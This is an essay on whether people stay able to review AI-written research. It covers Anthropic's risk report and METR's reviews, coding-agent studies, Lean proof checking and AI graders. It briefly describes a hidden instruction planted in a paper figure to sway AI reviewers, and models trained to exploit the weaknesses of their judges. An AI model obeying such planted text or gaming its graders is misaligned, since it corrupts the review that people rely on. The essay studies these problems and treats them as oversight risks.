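Eventually, someone has to combine many such results into a judgement about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one such judgement. It divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

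METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about their risks, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

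METR found Anthropic's conclusion plausible but rejected much of the support for it, as a good reviewer should be able to do. Nobody has a verified answer to this question, so their disagreement about the reasoning does not show how accurate either of them was. The reasons for the conclusion matter more for later models, because limited capabilities will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

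The reviewers also worked from Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the published version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the published report would have had good reason to trust the monitoring more, however much research experience they had.

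METR also had limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR does its own research, so its staff are probably closer to active researchers than to people who have stopped doing research. Nobody asked former researchers to assess the same report, so this case, like the two experiments, doesn't compare active and former researchers.

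METR had more access when it examined Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up research. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic sets this threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up, and reported in August that its models had not reached it.

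Anthropic withheld much more this time. METR could publish its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts could have offered another interpretation or noticed a mistake if they had been able to see it.

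## Software teams and AI lab staff who review more than they write

Software development is the nearest large-scale comparison for automated alignment research. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. Alignment researchers write a lot of code too, and Leike's team had handed most of its research coding to Claude by January 2026. Software companies also keep detailed logs of who wrote each change, who reviewed it and how long that took.

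Software reviewers get more help than alignment reviewers would, because they can run tests and users complain when a program breaks. If engineers became worse reviewers after they started writing less code, even with this help, that would be a bad sign for alignment research. Alignment researchers might get worse at reviewing even if engineers didn't, because they would have less help.

### Code review at firms that adopted agents

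In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) measured what happened to software teams after their firms adopted AI coding agents. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the November version covers 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and runs to August 2026.

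Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. If output rose by 40 percent at the adopters and 10 percent at the others, they would attribute the difference to the agents. This assumes that output would have changed similarly in both groups without the agents. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible because the timing of adoption depended heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took. A firm that reorganised its teams when it bought the agents could still distort the result.

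Engineers submit code for review in batches called pull requests. Many firms track tasks as "issues" in a program called Jira and mark an issue resolved once the code is in use.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
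| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | more | +38.6% |

Firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more work. The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent in resolved issues. That limit is a little below the November estimate, so the results are still changing as newer agents enter the data. Chen and Stratton also checked whether engineers had taken on bigger tasks, and found no evidence that the average issue had become longer.

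Woodruff reports that time spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7 percent while time spent on reviewing rose by 43.4 percent. If both figures cover the same work, the ratio of writing time to reviewing time fell by almost half (0.773 / 1.434 = 0.54). Checking therefore lost some of its advantage over producing because agents had made producing faster, even though the reviewers had not changed. These figures do not contradict Leike's claim, which compares checking with doing the work by hand.

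### Why the reviews took longer

Reviewers might take longer to approve changes because they have lost some skill or because they have too much to read. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer before anyone started reviewing them, and that wait depends little on a reviewer's skill. The number of pull requests rose 35.7 percent and reviewing time rose 43.4 percent, so reviewers spent only about 6 percent more time on each pull request. Most of the extra delay was probably waiting, including waiting for the author to make corrections.

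The code may also have been worse. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the August version, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request although the pull requests were no larger. Reviewers can request more changes even while catching a smaller share of the faults, so this increase is compatible with a decline in their skill. Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 out of 100 faults. If agents doubled the number of faults to 200 and reviewers caught only 60 percent of them, they would flag 120 faults instead of 80 but miss 80 instead of 20.

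Unfamiliar code is another likely cause. In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), people said they used agents largely for code, domains or technologies they did not know well. Of the 67 who explained what had slowed them down, 49 percent mentioned wrong or low-quality output, some of which had looked plausible, and 18 percent mentioned checking it. When someone submits code they don't fully understand, the reviewer has to work out more of it.

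Some firms also became more careful. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written changes had caused outages at the engineer's company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule would make reviews take longer no matter how skilled the senior engineers were.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had written that most teams under this kind of pressure approve code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data. The result is moderately reassuring, but it covers only bugs that somebody reported. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms willing to pay for Jellyfish may be more disciplined than most.

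Fast reviews are as hard to interpret as slow ones. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reported that open-source projects closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent about ten times faster than those from people, and raised doubts about how carefully anyone had read the agent's code. But the agent's pull requests may have closed faster because its tasks were smaller and simpler.

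The engineers in Chen and Stratton's data spent less time writing code, but the drop was under a quarter, so the study is mainly about reviewers who still write code and have a heavier load. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. People often gain this knowledge by writing the code, and even an excellent programmer lacks it when joining a new project. As agents rewrite more of a program, fewer people will know it from having written it. An alignment team could similarly lose track of what its own earlier experiments had tried, even if all its members remained good researchers.

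### What Anthropic's staff said about losing practice

Some engineers at Anthropic have noticed the problem in themselves. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so they still checked most of what Claude did. One person estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70 percent of their job.

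The study calls the resulting worry the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried much more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer needed experience to recognise the danger in a proposal from Claude, which the engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest.

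Staff also described how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation, even though much of it is irrelevant to the bug. Claude can go straight to the bug, so an engineer who uses it may miss that learning. One employee could instantly recall details of older tools in conversation with colleagues, but had to ask AI about newer ones. Some engineers now do an occasional task by hand to maintain their skills, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

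Conversation with colleagues was changing too for some employees. One sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together. If Collins is right that people can keep up their judgement by talking with practitioners, the other half may be losing some of the conversation that would help them do so, as well as some practice.

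Other employees didn't see a problem. One said that Claude still made them think carefully and had sped up their learning by letting them test more ideas. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if necessary, which fits the finding that people relearn skills quickly. However, engineers can do this only if something alerts them that they need the skill again. A third objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will one day return to how it was before AI. This is a good answer to worries about having to write code by hand, but it doesn't help engineers who need the same knowledge to judge Claude's code.

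Anthropic did not report how many people held each view. It recruited about half of the respondents through open posts on internal message channels and interviewed the first 53 who agreed, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The answers were not anonymous, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Surveys would have trouble measuring a decline in reviewing skill, even if everyone answered honestly. Engineers can notice that they have forgotten a command or write code more slowly, but not that they have overlooked an error. How rusty they feel may therefore not reflect how many errors they miss.

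### The follow-up in October 2026

Anthropic's follow-up, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents were doing far more of the work than before. In August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Managing agents had risen from 10 to 22 percent of employees' work.

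People could not read everything their AI agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that an engineer or researcher reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents. In 40 hours of reading, they would get through about 9 percent of it. Much of the output may not be worth reading, but somebody has to decide which parts are. Some employees have one agent review another's work, so they get less practice at reviewing as well as writing.

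The follow-up did include a rough measure of quality. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that engineers deleted or undid agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is somewhat better evidence than asking people whether the code is good. However, engineers undo a change only if they find a fault in it, so the rate would also stay low if they were missing more faults. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random.

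Junior staff also fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Bainbridge had the same concern about the next generation of operators, and this problem could affect alignment reviewing sooner than skill loss among existing reviewers.

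Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the *Guardian* questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's account, shortly before a possible stock market listing by the company. Anthropic sells the agents whose effects it was describing, which is a reason for caution, particularly about its productivity figures.

### Developers disagree about reviewing without writing

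Many developers believe that people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it. *You Used to Know Good Code* describes a workplace where AI had made pull requests much larger and one or two engineers handled nearly all the big reviews. The leaders who should have backed them up had been away from the code for so long that they could not tell a sound pattern from one that had merely been generated. These leaders are a fairly close match for reviewers who have stopped doing research. But they had also moved into management and presumably spent little time reviewing, so we can't tell from this account whether their judgment suffered because they no longer wrote code or because they rarely read it.

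*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives a more specific reason. Programmers who work without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it first, or they soon get stuck. With an agent, they can get a working change without that understanding, so nothing forces them to acquire it. A reviewer can still choose to study the code closely, but a long queue of pull requests discourages it.

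The opposing view is that reviewing is a separate skill that improves with practice, and full-time reviewers would at least get plenty of that. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) calls reviewing the most leveraged skill in software now that the hard part of engineering is deciding whether to trust the code. One of Anthropic's engineers expected that learning to review AI's work properly would take longer and require more specialisation.

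In the later gymnastics experiment, practice at judging seemed to matter more than the ability to perform, but the ratings of medical journal reviewers fell even though they kept reviewing. Feedback may largely explain the difference. Software teams can give reviewers more feedback than journals do, because they can often trace a bug to a particular change and tell the person who approved it.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, rejects the premise that people need to stay good at reviewing code. He argues that agents can achieve every goal of code review more cheaply, and that people who are required to review agents' code can't keep up with the volume or provide meaningful assurance. A company could test his proposal on an ordinary website and return to human review if it failed, but in alignment research, people would be relying on agents to check work meant to establish whether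 such agents can be trusted.

### Comparing recent coding with faults caught

A direct test would check whether reviewers who had recently written more code caught more faults. Chen and Stratton's main results compare firms, and Anthropic's interviews record impressions, so neither does this.

Company logs contain much of the information needed to test whether reviewers miss more bugs when they write less code. For each approved change, an analyst could count how much code the reviewer had written by hand in the previous six months, and check whether anyone later traced a bug to the change. The analyst would have to separate handwritten code from code that an agent wrote under the engineer's name. Senior engineers may write less and probably also review the riskiest changes, so more bugs could get past them even if they were better reviewers. Assigning changes to reviewers at random would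 address this problem, but the count would still miss bugs that nobody found.

Planting known faults, as the *BMJ* did with medical papers, would also solve that problem. If active reviewers caught 80 percent of the planted faults and lapsed reviewers caught 70 percent, each group would need about 290 attempts, by a standard calculation, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty reviewers per group could make roughly that many attempts by looking for ten faults each, but the experiment would need more people if some reviewers were consistently much better than others. A large software company could probably find enough volunteers, but few alignment teams have 30 people who have stopped doing research.

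## Checks that rely less on the reviewer's own skill

A lab that worries about its reviewers' skill could try to rely on it less. If a program finds the errors in a piece of research, it hardly matters whether the reviewer could have found them too. Mathematicians have come closest to this kind of checking with proof assistants such as Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

In an ordinary paper, a mathematician may call a step obvious and leave it to the reader. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that computers generally do the checking. Authors using Lean can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in its main library, mathlib, instead of proving them again.

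Lean's kernel, a small program inside it, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports one that undermined its guarantee. However, Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users can export proofs and check them independently. A false proof would then have to get past several programs instead of one.

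Formal proofs used to be extremely slow to write. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and could do it in 30 hours by November. The startup Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process. All the errors were minor and correctable, but they had remained in the literature until a program had to check every step.

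### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the error by reading the statement.

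Lean would at least reject every attempt to prove that version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a mistake in a definition means that nothing can meet it, any claim about all objects that meet it is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of that claim.

Some statements are also very long. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. A reader needs to check only the 5,600 or so lines that contain the crucial definitions, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

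Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof, and it seems to suit reviewers who have stopped doing research. A mathematician who retired ten years ago might be unable to prove anything new about groups but could still notice a wrong definition, which is closer to recognition than to recall. But a mathematician who never learned Lean would have to trust someone else's translation of the code.

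In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other formalisation experts (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They warn that a poor job would probably do lasting damage. A mistaken definition in a widely used library could affect every later theorem that relies on it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than mathematicians could read, with results on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

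None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, although about 45 percent of all the manuscripts did. This fits the idea that formal proofs keep out such errors, but it is weak evidence, because the three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake in a random manuscript would have had about a 55 percent chance of being in one without Lean code. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean rejects a proof with a sign error in it.

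OpenAI presented some of the manuscripts as less certain than others. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for frontier research.

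Leech and colleagues also noted four days after the release that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November, Xena reported that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Someone who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result, and a person had to read the code to find out that it had not.

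Few alignment results are theorems. Researchers could use Lean to check a mathematical argument about a training method, but to check a claim like "this model is not scheming", they would first have to agree on what it means precisely enough to state it formally. For most alignment research, AI reviewers are a more realistic way than Lean to relieve people of checking.

### Can a model grade what it cannot solve?

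Researchers have tested whether AI models can judge answers to questions the models could not answer themselves. The debate about human reviewers also concerns whether evaluating work depends on being able to produce it.

An early result was that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to grade answers to it correctly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but graded incorrectly after reading wrong answers to it. The remedy was to have the model solve the problem first and then refer to its own solution while grading. An active researcher can do something similar by deciding how to run an experiment before reading how someone else ran it, but a reviewer who no longer does research has less to compare the paper with.

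Later work found that a model's ability to solve a problem does affect how it grades answers. Krumdick and colleagues reported in *No Free Labels* (2025) that a model's grading changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison in *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which 15 models attempted more than 4,000 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and graded one another's answers without seeing the reference solutions. Each grader's score was the average of the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing would earn 50 percent.

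On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more also graded better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, grading improved at first as graders got better at maths, then levelled off at around 65 percent. On hard reasoning problems, the graders did worse than guessing.

The graders' written reasoning suggests why. These models tended to check an answer partly by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, when a grader rejected a correct answer, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39.1 percent of the time.

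Zhou and colleagues also found that better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake. The grader was the same in both cases, so a falling detection rate does not necessarily mean that the reviewer has lost skill.

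A low detection rate may be tolerable if errors become rare enough. Suppose the weak model gets 50 out of 100 answers wrong and the strong one gets 15 wrong. At those rates, the grader would miss 16 of the weak model's errors and about 12 of the strong model's. Fewer errors would get through, but they would be the most convincing ones.

### Stricter or better at finding errors?

All these models are now well out of date. A newer benchmark, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), tested models such as GPT-5.5 on writing proofs for 31 problems and grading 91 proofs of the same problems. Skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly with skill at grading them (a rank correlation of 0.21), but its correlation with skill at rejecting invalid proofs was 0.78. This looks like strong support for the view that finding errors depends on being able to do the work.

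Another possible explanation is strictness, since a grader who rejects more proofs will catch more of the bad ones even without understanding them any better. GPT-5.5 was among the best at both writing proofs and rejecting invalid ones, but it also rejected many valid proofs. Some weaker models did about as well overall but accepted too many proofs. Thirty-one problems are too few to tell whether the better provers were stricter, more perceptive or both. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model might prefer a strict reviewer anyway, since wrongly accepting a paper could do far more harm than the delay from wrongly rejecting one.

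*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models were reliably better at checking facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. A possible explanation is that models with too little exposure can do neither, while models with a great deal can do both. Leike treated the advantage of checking as a property of the task, but in these experiments it also depended on how well the checker knew the material.

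None of these models closely resembles a lapsed reviewer. A model that cannot solve a problem usually never could, so it is more like an outsider. Larger models also tend to be better at everything, so solving and grading could improve together without one depending on the other. Comparing the same model on questions it can and cannot answer, as Krumdick and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to grade. A closer test would be to take a model that writes good proofs, train it until it can no longer write them, and measure how much of its grading ability remains. Researchers could do this in days, while a human reviewer might take years to lapse.

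### Choosing the best of many papers

Some of what people want from review is a choice among many candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) works out how much an imperfect judge loses when picking the best of N. If quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation ρ between them, then:

expected quality of the top-rated candidate = ρ × expected quality of the truly best candidate

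Both qualities are measured in standard deviations above the average. A judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore gets half the possible benefit. Simulations with 4,096 candidates gave 50.2 percent, almost exactly as predicted. With that many candidates, the best one is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, so this judge's pick averages about 1.8. A perfect judge could do as well with fewer than 20 candidates. Having AI agents write more papers is therefore a very inefficient way to make up for a poor reviewer.

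The formula also assumes that the agents do not adapt to the judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that both human raters and AI judges fail once models are trained hard enough to exploit their weaknesses, and that judges able to withstand this exist only in areas such as formal proofs, running code and games. It cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model's score from a fixed AI judge kept rising while the model's true quality peaked and then fell.

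People can also try to trick an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published biomechanics paper whose preprint hid an instruction to AI reviewers in a figure, in tiny letters matching the colour of the graph. A human reader would probably miss the instruction, but it would not work on them anyway. A human and an AI reviewer can therefore each guard against tricks that work on the other, provided the human does more than pass on the AI's verdict.

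### People reviewing with AI critics

AI critics could help people most with the hardest part of review, finding the error. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an experiment with such a critic at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into AI-written code and recorded them, and the researchers trained a model to point them out. The critic became much better at finding such bugs. People then judged whether programs were correct without running them or writing tests. In what Leike called a "resounding 'maybe'", those with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

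Leike hoped that a stronger critic would give a clearer answer. AI systems are now far better at finding bugs, but no one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Leike also did not report whether the critic helped people who had stopped programming more or less than those who still programmed. A new version could easily include that comparison.

In the same talk, he described training models to make their work easier to check. One model was trained to solve school maths problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the answers. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But the easier-to-check model was worse at maths than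 it could have been. A lab whose reviewers were losing skill might accept that trade for some research, though checking school maths is very different from deciding whether an experiment is evidence about a future AI system.

### Settling disagreements between AI reviewers

If AI reviewers read every paper first, people could concentrate on the ones the AI reviewers disagree about. To see how much the human reviewer's skill would still matter, suppose two AI reviewers check the 1,000 papers from the earlier example, 100 of which have a serious error. Each catches 80 percent of the flawed papers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. The lab accepts their verdict when they agree and asks a person when they don't.

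| Who checks the papers | Papers a person has to judge | Flawed papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Active reviewer alone, catching 80% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Lapsed reviewer alone, catching 50% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Two independent AI reviewers, then the active reviewer | 194 | about 10 |
| Two independent AI reviewers, then the lapsed reviewer | 194 | 20 |
| Two AI reviewers that always agree | 0 | 20 |

Two independent AI reviewers would both miss 4 of the flawed papers and disagree about 32 others. They would also disagree about 162 sound papers, so a person would have to judge 194. With this help, the lapsed reviewer does as well as the active reviewer did alone, while reading a fifth of the papers. With the same help, the active reviewer lets through half as many flawed papers as the lapsed reviewer.

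The last row is more worrying because AI reviewers with the same blind spots never disagree. 20 flawed papers get through without anyone consulting a person, so the person's skill makes no difference. Copies of one model would probably be closer to this case than to independent reviewers. Zhou and colleagues mention a finding by Lu and colleagues that checking works particularly well when the grader comes from a different family of models. Using such a grader might be a cheaper safeguard than retraining people. The lab could also send people a random sample of the papers on which the AI reviewers agree.

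The example assumes that people judge disputed papers as well as any others. Disputed papers may be harder to judge, but the human reviewer would have an AI reviewer's objection to start from. If the objection is about a bug in the code, someone who has not trained a model for years could probably confirm it. Confirming that a baseline was too weak requires knowing what a reasonable one would have been, which depends more on recent experience.

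### Deciding whether a measure captures alignment

People would also have to decide whether a measure captures what they care about, as mathematicians must decide whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Optimists can argue that this takes breadth more than hands-on skill. A person can see that a test for flattery rewards rudeness without training a model, and a philosopher or psychologist might notice something that an engineer would miss. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), De Moura compares the mathematician who uses Lean to a program manager, who sets the architecture of a project while others fill in the holes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that even in creative work without exact checks, judging is easier than producing because the producer must search a huge space of possibilities.

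But someone who writes a standard also has to search for acceptable answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models judge answers well against a given standard but leave out acceptable answers when they have to write the standard themselves. Checking is easy only once the standard exists, and anything missing from it affects every later verdict. The paper compares the gap between judging answers and listing them to the difference between recognition and recall. If reviewers who stop doing research lose recall first, writing the standard could be a poor job to leave to them.

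Bowkis and colleagues put even more weight on these judgements. They point out that apparently crisp work contains many small decisions, such as which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did there. An agent makes these decisions while running the experiment, and they can change what the result means. A person who sees only the finished measure may not know about these decisions.

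They also doubt that AI assistance can replace good judgement here. They argue that splitting a judgement into parts or staging a debate between AI systems may fail because neither method has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Since they consider even active researchers unreliable at this, having reviewers continue to do research would help only to a limited extent.

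The optimists are probably right about measures that someone has already proposed and explained. A broad-minded reviewer who no longer does research could read the examples, compare them with the stated aim and object to a poor match. It is harder to think of a new way that a model could pass the test and still be unsafe. Researchers who regularly try to break such tests get practice at this, but a reviewer who only reads about the tests may not. AI critics could suggest some of the ways, but the reviewer couldn't easily tell which ones they had left out.
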